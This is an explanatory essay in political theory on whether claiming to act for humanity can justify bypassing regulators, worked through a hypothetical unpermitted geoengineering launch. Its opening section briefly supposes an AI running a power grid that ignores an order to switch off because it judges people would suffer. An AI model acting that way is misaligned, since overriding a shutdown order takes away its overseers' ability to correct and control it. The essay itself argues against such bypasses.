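# Claims to act for humanity as a ground for bypassing oversight of advanced technology

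## What does it mean to claim to act for humanity?

A claim to act for humanity is a public statement that someone is acting on behalf of all people, sometimes including people not yet born. States, movements and companies have all made such claims, often harmlessly. In 1969 the United States left a plaque on the Moon stating that its astronauts "came in peace for all mankind". The Occupy protesters of the 2010s called themselves the 99 percent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in its charter to put its duty to humanity first. An AI system, or a small group that controls one, might one day make the claim too. For example, a system that runs a national power grid might ignore an order to switch off because it calculates that too many people would suffer.

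The claim becomes a political problem when someone offers it as a reason to bypass institutional oversight. Institutional oversight means any standing body or rule that can question, delay, change or stop what an actor does with a technology, such as a law, a court, a regulator, a legislature or a company board. Bypassing oversight means acting without it, around it or against it. Persuading a regulator or changing the law by lawful means is not a bypass. Whether a claim to act for humanity can ever justify a bypass depends on what exactly the claimant is claiming.

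Suppose a hypothetical firm wants to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. Its founder is sincere, and the science is respectable but unsettled. Its country requires a permit, and the environmental regulator expects its review to take two years. The firm sends up its balloons without a permit and announces that it has acted "for future generations". In reality, lone actors have released material into the air and the sea.

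### The parts of the claim

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) proposes studying political representation as a claim that people make and others accept or reject. Political theorists have often treated it instead as a fact that elections produce. In Saward's account, a representative claim has five parts. A maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is a picture of a real referent.

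In the stratosphere case, the maker is whoever writes the announcement, say, the founder. The subject is the firm, presented as a far-sighted guardian. The object is "future generations" as the announcement describes them, people who will inherit a hot planet and want above all for somebody to have cooled it. The referent is the actual people who will be born, whose climates, farms and opinions will differ. The audience is everyone the founder hopes to win over today, including newspaper readers, investors and perhaps the regulator.

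Most of the trouble comes from the gap between object and referent. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt himself. Some critics have complained that to speak of a "referent" is to assume, without saying so, a reality behind all descriptions. Fossen answers in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that the referent is just whatever two rival portrayals must both be about if they are to contradict each other. A farmer who replies that his grandchildren will need their monsoon more than a cooler summer can dispute the founder's portrayal only because both of them are talking about the same grandchildren.

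In *Making Representations*, Saward holds that a representative claim gains democratic legitimacy only when the appropriate constituency accepts it under suitable conditions, and that no outside theorist can decide for that constituency. For "humanity" the constituency is everyone, and for "future generations" it is people who do not exist yet. A living audience can challenge a claim by asking, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" The unborn cannot ask this, and living people who ask it for them are making a representative claim of their own. Theorists have proposed substitute tests for representatives whom nobody elected, but the firm cannot point to acceptance by the people it names.

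Saward also hypothesises that people state such claims loudly when the claims are new or controversial, and leave them unspoken when they are built into familiar institutions. A member of parliament seldom has to announce that she represents her constituency, but the anti-globalisation demonstrators at Genoa had to tell western governments that they stood for the oppressed. The firm also has to state its claim openly. Sometimes the person making the claim is also its audience, as in Saward's example of a teacher who privately thinks of himself as representing his students' interests. Similarly, a founder who goes over his reasons alone before a launch can come away feeling authorised by a claim that nobody else has heard or contested.

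The regulator, like the firm, is making a claim. Saward argues in *Liminal representation* that even an elected parliament rests on claims that people can contest, as regimes in Egypt and Tunisia found. He adds that free and fair elections remain a profound source of strength for the winners' claims. It is therefore useful to compare what supports the firm's claim with what supports the regulator's.

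### Three statements that sound alike

"For future generations" can mean at least three things:

- This benefits humanity.
- Humanity would want this.
- I have the right to decide this for humanity.

The first claim is about consequences. Assessing it takes climate models and crop data, as well as a judgement about how to weigh one region's gain against another's loss. The second is about what people would choose, and people sometimes refuse things that would benefit them. The third is about whether whoever decides has the right to do so, which cannot be settled with climate models. If a neighbour repaints your front door while you are on holiday, the door may look better and you might well have agreed to the colour, but the neighbour still had no right to make that decision for you.

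Fossen's analysis explains why the three are easy to confuse. He distinguishes portraying a group as having certain interests from claiming to represent it, and neither implies the other. His example is a spokesperson for retirees who says she is there to speak for the elderly, that they deserve their pensions, and that the government should leave the retirement age alone. In one sentence she claims a role, describes a group and argues for a policy, and an opponent could accept any one of these while rejecting the others. The founder's announcement has the same structure, so a critic can agree that the planet needs cooling without agreeing that the firm speaks for anyone.

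Philosophers make a similar distinction about what gives a state its standing. Schmidtz, in *Justifying the State*, distinguishes teleological justification, which compares forms of government by how well they serve certain goals, from emergent justification, which sets constraints on the process by which a government arises. "This benefits humanity" is a teleological defence, whereas "I have the right" usually needs an account of who gave the right and how. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, likewise treats the justification of the state and the legitimacy of a state as two ideas whose relation has to be worked out, so showing that an institution is valuable does not by itself establish its right to rule.

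Legitimacy, then, is the right to decide for others, which is different from deciding well. *Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) asks why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. The word also has a descriptive sense, from the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if its people believe in its authority. The normative sense, the right to decide, matters for the firm because a bypass could be popular and still wrongful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls allowed that institutions can be legitimate yet unjust, while Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes even a just order in the wrong way. In the balloon case, the regulator rather than the firm could therefore be the right body to decide, even if the firm is correct about the particles and the regulator is mistaken.

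Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives some reason to doubt this separation. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first's directives than by deciding for himself. If the firm understands the climate better than anyone, "this benefits humanity" might seem to imply "I have the right." But Raz was writing about directives that people can follow, and the firm gives none. It changes the sky over people who had no part in the matter. The regulator can also use Raz's argument for itself, perhaps with better reason if its review includes the firm's critics as well as the firm.

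Authorisation is an act by which the represented give someone the right to act for them, before or after that person acts. Election is the familiar form, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* also covers selection by lot. Accountability, which keeps that right in bounds, is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgement. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls that person or body a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor may then face consequences, imposed by the forum or by another body.

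Bovens insists that transparency is not enough for accountability. If the founder streams the launch live and publishes all the flight data, anybody can look, but he has not yet had to answer to anybody. *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A founder can have plenty of the virtue without being subject to any mechanism. In practice, this founder would be subject to some, because investors can withdraw their money, courts can fine him and newspapers can damage his reputation, but future generations cannot use any of these mechanisms.

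### The argument for a bypass, step by step

With these terms the founder's reasoning can go down on paper.

1. Releasing the particles would benefit humanity.
2. The permit rule would stop the release, or delay it until much of the benefit is gone.
3. The permit rule exists to serve people and has no authority except what it draws from them.
4. The firm has the right to decide, on humanity's behalf, whether the release goes ahead.
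5. When a rule of this kind blocks a decision by someone with the right to decide for humanity, the rule must give way.
6. So the firm may release the particles without a permit.

Premise 4 is the one that depends on the third statement, though people can easily spend the whole dispute on premises 1 and 2, which are predictions. Without premise 4, the remaining premises show at most that the regulator should grant the permit quickly or that the legislature should change the rule. They do not show that the firm may act as if either had happened. Many rejected applicants believe premises 1 and 2 about their own projects.

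The argument also switches groups between premises 3 and 4. The people behind the permit rule are the citizens of one country, whereas the firm claims to act for everyone, everywhere, for centuries to come. That larger group may well have a stake that the national rule neglects, but this does not mean it has chosen the firm to represent it.

The founder might replace premise 4 with a general principle that anyone may set aside a rule when doing so would benefit humanity. But someone has to judge whether it would, so the principle still assumes a right to decide for humanity and gives that right to everyone. A second firm, equally sincere and convinced that the particles will ruin the monsoon, could use the same principle to justify sending up its own unlicensed material to counteract them.

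The founder might instead make a weaker claim, that he does no wrong by launching, without asserting a right that others must respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar status, a "liberty to rule", as one concept of political authority. Someone can have this liberty whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. But a bare liberty would not support premise 5, that the rule must give way, because the regulator might have an equal liberty to ground the founder's balloons.

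### What could support the right to decide

Claimants have three main grounds for premise 4. One is a mandate, the claim that the people have authorised the act. This ground has the longest history, and John Locke held that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". The firm might cite a petition or a poll, but unborn people have taken part in neither. Movements often claim the people's authority more loosely. Hayat (2022), in *Unrepresentative Claims*, contrasts a mandate with embodiment, a medieval idea in which a part stands for the whole without being appointed, and he counts "We are the 99 percent" among the claims by which protesters embody the people.

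Trusteeship is the claim to hold power for the benefit of others and to use one's own judgement, under duties that others can enforce. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance need not ask the child. Trusteeship is therefore a more natural ground than a mandate for anyone who claims to act for people not yet born, provided that somebody can hold the trustee to account. Saward's caution applies to both grounds. Following people's instructions and serving their good both require knowing their interests, and would-be representatives tend to ascribe interests to people while claiming only to report them.

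To plead emergency is to claim that breaking the rule was the only way to prevent a grave and imminent harm. This is a much narrower claim than a standing right to decide, because it covers a single urgent act. The firm would have to show that waiting two years for review was itself dangerous, which is hard to do for a problem that unfolds over decades.

### How far a bypass goes, and what it does to others

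Bypasses differ in how much of the check they leave working. Four versions of the launch show the range.

| Degree of bypass | What the firm does | What the regulator can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring the rule | Launches without applying, and hides nothing | Investigate, fine the firm, stop later launches |
| Hiding from it | Launches at night and logs the flights as weather research | Nothing until someone finds out |
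| Pre-empting it | Launches the week before the regulator's ruling | Judge and punish, but too late to prevent |
| Open disobedience | Announces the date, launches in defiance of a ban, stays to answer for it | Question, judge, punish, and try to stop the launch |

Bovens's account of accountability helps to sort these four. Hiding denies a forum the information it needs to act at all. Pre-empting still allows the forum to question and penalize the actor, but not to prevent the act. Open disobedience leaves every stage of accountability intact, which makes it the easiest of the four to defend, though turning oneself in does not remove particles already released into the stratosphere. This order is not a strict ranking of wrongs, since a secret release of a few grams may matter less than a public release that nobody can reverse.

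Another distinction is between refusing to take part in something and imposing something on others that they cannot avoid. An engineer at the firm who will not load the balloons is refusing, and she needs no theory about humanity to do so. Hayat found that leaders of the French Yellow Vests, the protest movement that began over fuel taxes in 2018, repeatedly insisted that they represented only themselves. The engineer can say the same because she claims a right only over her own affairs, but the founder has to claim a right over other people's affairs because nobody under the particles can opt out.

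Refusing to take part is harder to distinguish from imposing a result on others when they depend on the person who refuses. If the only maker of a vaccine declines to sell it, the people who go without cannot avoid the result, so "I am only declining to take part" is a weak defense.

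## Can humanity authorise anyone to act for it?

A mandate from humanity would be the best support for the founder's fourth premise, that the firm has the right to decide on humanity's behalf whether the balloons go up. If humanity had told him to launch, a permit office that serves only some of those people would have a weak case for stopping him. Revolutionaries have used this reasoning against kings and old assemblies, sometimes successfully. Thomas Hobbes, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès worked out its main parts. All three traced political authority back to the people, but they disagreed about how a people can exercise it.

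### How a crowd comes to have a will

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes points out that the Latin *persona* meant a stage mask, and he calls anyone who speaks or acts for another an "actor". The "author" is the person who owns the actor's words and deeds, much as a landlord owns a house. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor has it only if whoever held the right first grants it. A farmer who sends an agent to sell a horse is bound by the sale of the horse, but not by the sale of the barn if the agent sells that too.

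A crowd has many wills, so it cannot authorise anyone as a single author. Hobbes argues that it becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it, provided this happens "with the consent of every one of that multitude in particular". The crowd's only unity is that of its representative. As Fossen summarises Hobbes's view, the people exists only in being represented. The seminar notes *Authorization* reproduce the words Hobbes imagined each person saying to every other: "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself", on condition that the other does the same.

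On these terms, the founder's claim to act for humanity is weak. Hobbes says that nobody is bound by an agreement he did not author, and that when an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. Hobbes does allow people to speak for things that cannot authorise anyone, such as a bridge or a hospital, but the overseer's authority then comes from the owners or governors, so there must already be a state. Even the pagan gods held property through officers whom the state appointed, although "an idol is nothing". A founder who speaks for humanity with no authors and no government behind him has less claim to authority than those officers did.

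He could reply that no real state has collected the consent of every inhabitant either. That is true, and the regulator would fail a test of unanimous consent just as the firm would. But the regulator has a weaker form of consent, because citizens elected the legislature that created it and can elect another that abolishes it. The firm has no comparable consent from anyone except its shareholders.

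Rousseau thought Hobbes was wrong to suppose that people can hand over their will at all. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that sovereignty consists in the general will, the will of the citizens for their common good, and that a will "is either the same, or other; there is no intermediate possibility". A citizen can send someone to carry out her decision, but if that person decides for her, the decision is his, however devoted he is to her. Deputies are therefore only stewards, who "can carry through no definitive acts", and a law that the people have not ratified in person is no law. For this reason, Rousseau thought the English were free only during elections and were slaves the rest of the time.

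Rousseau accepted that only a very small city could live by this view. Even in Rome, at the time of the Gracchi, some citizens had to vote from the rooftops. His argument does not support people who appeal to the popular will against their institutions, though they often sound like him, since an unelected founder is further from the general will than the deputies he despised. Rousseau makes one exception. The people can and should have representatives in the executive power, which only applies the law. The founder could use that exception only if humanity had already made a law that called for the launch.

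### The power above the constitution

Sieyès found a way for a large country to act as a sovereign people without gathering all its citizens in one place. A churchman who hated the aristocracy, he published *What Is the Third Estate?* in January 1789 (the first text in the 2014 collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès*). France's old assembly, the Estates-General, was about to meet in three orders, the clergy, the nobility and everyone else, and the first two wanted one vote for each order. By Sieyès's count, this would give 200,000 people two thirds of the votes in a country of 26 million. Those two orders could then outvote the commoners on everything, including any change to the voting rules.

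Sieyès's solution was to distinguish two kinds of power. Legislatures and ministries have constituted power. They exist only through the constitution and cannot change the terms on which they hold office. The nation has constituent power, the power to make the constitution, and keeps it after the constitution is made. Sieyès wrote that "the nation is prior to everything" and that only natural law stands above it.

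He gives several reasons why no constitution can bind the nation. Nobody stood above the nation to impose one. The nation cannot have bound itself, because a contract with oneself can be cancelled at any moment. It would also be foolish to try, since a tyrant who held power briefly could trap the people in procedures that left them no lawful way out. And when the bodies set up by a constitution disagree about the constitution itself, as they were doing in France, none of them can be the judge.

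Sieyès gives the classical justification for bypassing institutions. He argues that a nation of 26 million cannot assemble, so it sends "extraordinary representatives", who stand in for it and are not bound by any existing constitutional form. He says that "reality is everything, the form is nothing", so it does not matter how they were chosen or how they debate.

Sieyès's pamphlet locates the nation in the 40,000 parishes of France. Groups of twenty or thirty parishes would elect deputies, and the choice would pass up through the provinces to the capital. The extraordinary representatives would have a limited time to settle the constitution and no other task. Sieyès did not want them to sit afterwards in the assembly they had designed, because they might look after their own future seats. He was permissive only about who may call the nation together, asking who does *not* have that right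 in an emergency. The king may do it, though he has no authority to decide the constitution himself. On this account, anyone may put the question to the nation, but only the nation may answer it.

Sieyès's own career shows how hard that distinction is to maintain. The deputies of 1789 took the name he had proposed for them, the National Assembly. Ten years later he conspired with Napoleon, whom he saw as the guardian of the Revolution. The collection's editors write that he underestimated Napoleon's will to power. The chapter *Abbé Sieyès* finds a paradox in his theory too, because he was one of the first theorists of modern representation, yet some of his ideas look hostile to it. Loughlin, in *On constituent power*, calls the concept a democratic aspiration "of uncertain institutional form". If no form limits constituent power, it is hard to say in advance who is exercising it and who is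 only claiming to.

### From a nation to everyone

Sieyès did not extend the argument past the nation. He pictured nations as individuals in a state of nature, each with its own will and no civil forms over it. According to Loughlin, the idea of constituent power depends on people recognising "the people" as the ultimate source of authority and thinking of a constitution as something that somebody creates. Humanity has created no constitution. The nearest thing, the United Nations Charter, is an agreement between governments, and it opens with "We the peoples", in the plural.

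A defender of the founder could go back to the first stage of Sieyès's story, in which isolated individuals already count as a nation because they wish to unite. If a few thousand people can become a nation this way, perhaps eight billion can. But somebody would first have to decide whose wishes count, and then find out whether those people wish to unite.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Frederick Whelan gave it its standard form in 1983. Democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who is in the group (quoted in Torbjörn Tännsjö, *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*). Suppose the firm's country plans a referendum on the launch, and farmers in a monsoon region abroad ask to vote in it. The country could hold a preliminary vote on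 whether to admit them. If only its citizens take part, they are deciding whether to keep their own exclusive right to vote. If the farmers take part too, somebody has already decided that they should have a say. Another vote on who may take part in the preliminary one would raise the same problem.

Gillerke (2022), in *Voice and Vote*, separates the question of how a democratic people first comes into existence from the question of how an existing one should draw its boundaries. Robert Dahl had complained that political philosophers took the first for granted, as if it had been settled in prehistory. Sofia Näsström argues that a people needs justification just as a government does, and that history cannot supply it. Gillerke finds no principle that settles the original founding and proposes to treat legitimacy as something a democracy keeps re-establishing, partly by correcting its exclusions.

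Choosing "humanity" as the group removes a good part of the problem, since no living person is left outside to object. But people would still have to choose between counting people and counting countries. On the particles, the two counts could give opposite results if a few populous countries wanted cooling and many small ones feared for their rain. A vote could not settle which method to use, because somebody would first have to pick a method for counting that vote.

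Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks Whelan gave up on the problem too soon. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal for judging arrangements. Even if the method can't be used to settle who should take part, the ideal might provide an answer. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists the three main proposals, which would give a say to the people a decision affects, the people subject to it, or the people who share national, social or cultural ties. The third is less favoured than the other two, and it would be an odd guide for a technology whose effects cross borders.

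### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle, as Fung and Gray state it, is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They open with a case much like that of the balloon firm. A man called McHooligan is running a climate scheme in Texas. Foreigners whose interests it affects have no democratic way to object, and one country sends in soldiers for "climate peacekeeping". Under the principle, everyone in the world, including Texans, should have had a say.

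Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, taken to its limit, would have nearly everyone on earth voting on nearly everything. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. The safe course is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then cannot distinguish one electorate from another, which was its original purpose. Goodin himself thought such universal voting unworkable and proposed, as a second best, a body of international law under which people could claim compensation for what others' decisions did to them.

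As *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) explains, a less sweeping version must specify whether actual, probable or merely possible effects count, and whether every interest counts or only the weightier ones. These choices greatly change who counts as affected by a village parking rule, but they matter very little for a technology that alters the weather over every farm, because almost everyone is affected on any of the readings. The same is roughly true of an AI model powerful enough to change how people everywhere work. The expansive reading therefore looks quite sensible for such technologies, though absurd as a general rule.

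The rival principle gives a say to those who are subject to a decision. If being subject means being under the law, this principle would leave out the monsoon farmers, because the permit rule does not bind them even though the particles reach them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, look for the best version of the principle and still find serious difficulties in it. They suggest resolving these by treating it as part of the all-affected principle. Gillerke would keep both principles and use them to support different kinds of inclusion, which he calls voice and vote. The farmers might then have a right to be heard at the permit office but no right to vote.

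By this standard, the regulator answers to too few people, and the firm answers to even fewer. The founder's best point is that delay also affects everyone. Billions of people will live through the heat during the two-year review, and none of them voted for it. The all-affected principle does not favour the status quo, so this is a real argument for a wider and faster procedure. But it does not justify letting the founder decide, because his decision would also exclude the people he says the regulator excluded.

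### Invoking humanity against someone

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought the trouble lay in the word "humanity" itself. His argument needs an answer, although his active involvement with National Socialism makes him an awkward source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* places him among the most important critics of liberalism and gives that involvement as the main reason the value of his work is disputed.

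In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt holds that politics depends on the possibility of telling friends from enemies. Humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", because an enemy is still a human being. So a war in the name of humanity is one particular state's war, in which that state claims the word for itself and denies it to its opponent. Schmitt concludes, adapting a line from the anarchist Proudhon, that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." He thinks this makes war crueller, because an enemy placed outside humanity has no claim to the restraint that human beings owe each other. He recalls that the jurist Pufendorf quoted with approval Francis Bacon's remark that nature itself had proscribed certain peoples, such as Indians who ate human flesh, and Schmitt adds that the Indians of North America "were then exterminated."

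The founder's announcement works in a similar way on a small scale, though nobody at the permit office faces anything of the kind. If the firm acts for humanity, an official who wants two more years of data is holding humanity up, and a farmer who fears for the monsoon is presumably opposing humanity too. Both lose some of their standing to object before anyone has heard their objections.

Schmitt's maxim is too strong as a claim about motives. Many people invoke humanity sincerely, and he offers no evidence that everyone who does so is cheating. He also concedes that eighteenth-century writers used the idea of humanity to oppose feudal privilege, which was a way of including people. Because the word can also be used to exclude people, it is fair to ask whether anyone who claims to act for humanity still counts his critics as part of it.

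Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known cosmopolitan reply, in an essay for the bicentenary of Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace*. *Human Rights in the Cosmopolitan Democracy According to Habermas* describes the position he was attacking. Schmitt's followers say that moral universalism leads to total war because it turns a political opponent into an evil one, and that only a return to the old European law between sovereign states can limit war. Habermas agrees that it is dangerous to turn moral condemnation directly on an enemy. His remedy is a cosmopolitan legal order, with defined offences and rights for the accused, in which an opponent becomes a party to a case and can defend himself.

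This may well answer Schmitt, though it depends on a legal order that exists only in part. Habermas makes it safe to act in humanity's name by sending such claims through courts and procedures. The balloon firm's founder wants to invoke humanity as a reason to bypass them, so Habermas's argument doesn't support the firm.

### People who do not exist yet

Future generations, for whom the firm said it was acting, cannot consent now. The closest case in Hobbes is a child. A guardian can act for a child, but the child becomes the author of the guardian's actions only if he judges them reasonable once he reaches the age of reason. Until then, the guardian needs authority from whoever has the right to govern the child. Gillerke notes that Finland, Wales, Israel and Hungary have made provisions to adapt their institutions to the needs of future generations. A legislature that appoints a guardian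 for future people roughly meets Hobbes's requirement, but a founder who appoints himself does not.

The comparison with a child also fails because the decision can change which future people exist, whereas the child who will one day judge the guardian already exists and will be the same person whatever the guardian does with the inheritance. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. Cooling the world would change its weather, which would alter harvests, jobs and journeys, and therefore who meets whom and when. After enough generations, the cooled and uncooled worlds might have no inhabitants in common.

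No single group of people can answer the founder's question of whether future generations would agree to the launch, because whoever launches the particles also determines which people will be born. The people born in the cooled world would not have existed without the particles, so they cannot say that the launch made them worse off unless their lives are so bad that they would rather not have lived. The people who would have been born without the launch will never exist, so they cannot object to it.

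The regulator's refusal also settles who will be born, so non-identity gives neither side an advantage. It also doesn't mean that the living may do as they like to the future. Many philosophers hold that it is wrong to create a world where people live badly when one could have created a world where other people lived well, even if nobody in the worse world has a personal complaint. Such a duty does not depend on anyone's permission, so it cannot show that the founder has permission.

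### Approval after the deed

If humanity cannot consent in advance, perhaps it can consent afterwards. Ordinary agency sometimes works this way. The farmer whose agent sold the barn without authority may like the price and let the sale stand. Some founding moments in politics look similar. *Constituent Moments* (2010), by the political theorist Jason Frank, studies occasions when speakers with no authority to speak for the people did so anyway and, where they succeeded, changed who was entitled to speak. One case is Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and in 1852 told an audience in Rochester what the Fourth of July meant to a slave.

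Montanaro's *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* explains how such a claim could be democratic even though no people has authorised it. Someone names an injustice that others have felt separately and in silence. Those others recognise themselves in the description, begin to act as a group, and can then accept or reject the person who spoke for them. This is an attractive answer to the boundary problem, because the same process forms the people and lets it approve the claim. It leaves open how well self-appointed speakers represent the group.

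What makes it work is that the audience can still say no. Douglass's listeners could have walked out. In 1787 the delegates at Philadelphia, whose task was to revise the Articles of Confederation, wrote a new constitution instead, which is about as clear a bypass as one could ask for. But the document had no force until conventions in nine states had approved it, and then only among the states that had. The delegates had exceeded their instructions to produce a proposal. (Enslaved people and nearly all women had no part in the approval, so the boundary problem came back at that stage.)

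People can reject a proposal before it takes effect, but if they reject an irreversible act, such as a launch, after it has happened, they can only punish the actor or demand compensation. Rousseau held that stewards may never carry out a "definitive act", and the phrase fits such a launch well.

People could in principle refuse the particles by stopping the flights, since the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But if the firm had kept going for decades while greenhouse gases built up, stopping would quickly bring on the warming that the particles had masked. Voters would then be choosing between more particles and a shock that the founder had created. A vote to continue would be very weak evidence of whether they would have chosen to start.

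Ratification also fails when the act changes the people who ratify. Non-identity is the extreme case, but ordinary change may be enough. After fifty years, people would have grown up under the altered sky and planted crops that suit it. Companies and ministries would depend on the flights. Some of those the launch ruined would have moved away or died. A large majority might then sincerely approve, but much of that approval would result from the launch itself. The descendants of settlers can likewise sincerely ratify a conquest when few of the conquered are left to vote against it.

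Even a perfect ratification would come too late to guide the decision to launch. At launch, the founder can only predict that people will approve, and by Hobbes's rule the act is his own until someone else accepts responsibility for it. If the rains fail in the second year, the farmers' claim is against the founder, and he cannot shift the liability to future generations.

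## Can people nobody elected represent humanity?

The founder of the balloon firm has no mandate from humanity, but people have often spoken for others without one. Martin Luther King spoke for Black Americans far beyond his congregation, though no electorate had chosen him. *Self-Authorized Representatives* (Montanaro, 2008) quotes the singer Bono saying that he represents many people in Africa "who have no voice at all" and that they "haven't asked me to represent them." In 2000, after a year of protests in the name of the world's poor, *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" Governments had begun to consult the anti-poverty charity on debt relief.

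*The Economist* asked who elected such groups, and thought the obvious answer, nobody, settled the matter. Montanaro disagrees, because she thinks representation without elections can still be democratic. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein thinks the magazine asked the wrong question, and that what matters is how these groups use their power.

### When a self-appointed representative is democratic

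Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, distinguishes the people a representative claims to speak for (the claimed constituency) from the people who can authorise the representative and hold him to account (the authorising constituency). Bono claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease. His backers are the seven million or more members of ONE, the campaign he co-founded. Unless many of those members are also among the Africans he speaks for, his role may be paternalistic, even if he wins them more aid. In the balloon firm's case, the two groups cannot overlap, because the founder speaks for people not yet born and his investors are alive.

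Taken together, Montanaro's book and her earlier paper set five conditions for a self-appointed representative to be fully democratic.

1. Someone claims to represent a group. The claim can be implicit. Human Rights Watch does not say that it represents victims of abuse, but its stated mission implies it.
2. An audience with the power to decide accepts the claimant as a representative. Oxfam represented the poor at the World Bank because the Bank let it into the debt talks in that role. If the Bank had refused, Oxfam would have represented nobody there.
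3. The people who authorise the representative are largely the people he claims to represent.
4. Those people can object to what he does and get an answer.
5. The results are good for the group and for democracy more widely. Someone who speaks for people whom governments already serve well makes political inequality worse.

Anyone who meets conditions 1 and 2 is a representative, though possibly a terrible one. Montanaro's example of failure is Osama bin Laden, who claimed to act for the followers of Islam without consulting them and whose attacks Islamic authorities condemned. She uses the term "trustee" for someone who meets a group's needs without giving its members any say, and she accepts that a trustee may do a lot of good.

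Without elections, a claim to represent people has to be authorised gradually, after it is made. This happens as people join the organisation, the press and public come to agree with it, donors give money, and boards vote on its policies. Montanaro says the claim is unauthorised until some of this happens. People can later withdraw their support by leaving, which she calls exit, or try to change the organisation by complaining, which she calls voice. She extends both to outsiders, so an African farmer who has never joined ONE can still refuse to have Bono speak for him.

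This is a reasonable account of how King or Oxfam gained standing, but it gives most of the control to the wrong people. Members, donors and trustees control three of the four forms of authorisation that Montanaro lists. The people the campaign affects appear only under public agreement, the vaguest of the four. Fossen reports a related worry that if unelected representatives create their own constituency, neither prior authorisation nor later accountability constrains them as elections are supposed to. Montanaro relies on people's power to reject a claim, but that power helps only if they hear about the claim and somebody listens when they object.

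Nobody can meet the third condition for a group as large as humanity. Even ONE, a very large campaign, has fewer than one member for every thousand people alive. Someone who speaks for humanity can therefore be at most a trustee in Montanaro's sense, with some ways for people to object.

### Rubenstein's case against the question

Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, starts with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law. The section required companies to show that their minerals either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. By her account, two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, wrote the section with an analyst from a third, and helped choose who spoke when regulators discussed how to apply it. Congolese activists and outside academics had warned that mining companies would leave.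 Congolese organisations later estimated that the law had seriously harmed between 5 and 12 million people, counting miners' dependants. ENOUGH disputes this, and Rubenstein admits that nobody can settle it for certain.

If critics say the two groups represented the miners badly, the groups could reply that they never claimed to represent anyone and were only giving Congress their expert opinion. Rubenstein thinks this reply is hard to answer as long as the complaint is about representation, because people disagree about when a group is representing others. If it depends on what the group says about itself, any group can avoid the complaint by denying that it represents anyone. If it depends on what the audience believes, the group has no control over the standard that applies to it. If making claims about other people's interests is enough, the same report could equally count as research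 or as a contribution to public debate.

She also points out that campaigners do much besides represent people. They pass information to local groups, press governments to keep their promises and bring new people into a debate. Even when they represent people, they are often second best at it, because they know less about the place than local organisations do and don't suffer if they are wrong. It may be more democratic for them to step back and help somebody else speak.

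Rubenstein therefore treats such groups as holders of "quasi-governmental power", the power to shape what coercive institutions do, either directly or through public opinion. She describes four ways to misuse it:

- seriously harming the basic interests of poor and marginalised people;
- displacing those people or their more legitimate representatives;
- building up or keeping the capacity to interfere in their lives without having to take their interests into account;
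- making "lowball" offers, which people accept only because past or present injustice has left them with nothing better.

Oxfam does fairly well in her comparison. In 2011 it and three Ghanaian organisations published a report arguing that Ghana's health insurance scheme might cover as little as 18 percent of the population, while the official figures implied 62 percent. The insurance authority attacked the report as an attempt by Oxfam to "tarnish a home grown African initiative", then changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower figure. Nobody had elected Oxfam, but Ghanaian officials and organisations could argue with it in public, so it could not impose its view. The Congolese miners had no comparable chance to argue with ENOUGH in Washington.

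If Rubenstein is right, a group that says "we speak only for ourselves" while it drafts a law for other people still has to answer for what it does to them. On this view, lacking a mandate is also not a fault in itself, so a small campaign with no members can speak for humanity and do nothing wrong. How much a group must justify depends on how much power it has, so the same statement about the future of the species calls for more scrutiny when the head of a large AI company makes it than when a student with a placard does.

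She accepts that a group may sometimes be justified in misusing its power to prevent a much worse abuse by someone else. But she warns that the campaigners behind Section 1502 could have reasoned this way too, and that they helped silence the people who were saying that the mineral trade had little to do with the violence. Anyone who bypasses a regulator runs the same risk. The founder, for example, might have learned at the regulator's hearing that he was wrong about the monsoon.

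Rubenstein's account still relies on an idea of representation. Her claim that ENOUGH displaced "more legitimate" representatives requires a standard of legitimacy, which Montanaro's conditions could plausibly provide. Montanaro also has a good practical reason for calling campaigners representatives, arguing that they may otherwise feel answerable only to their funders. The two theories are more compatible than the dispute suggests, but Rubenstein's questions are more useful for judging claims to represent all of humanity, because everyone who makes such a claim fails the test of who authorised them.

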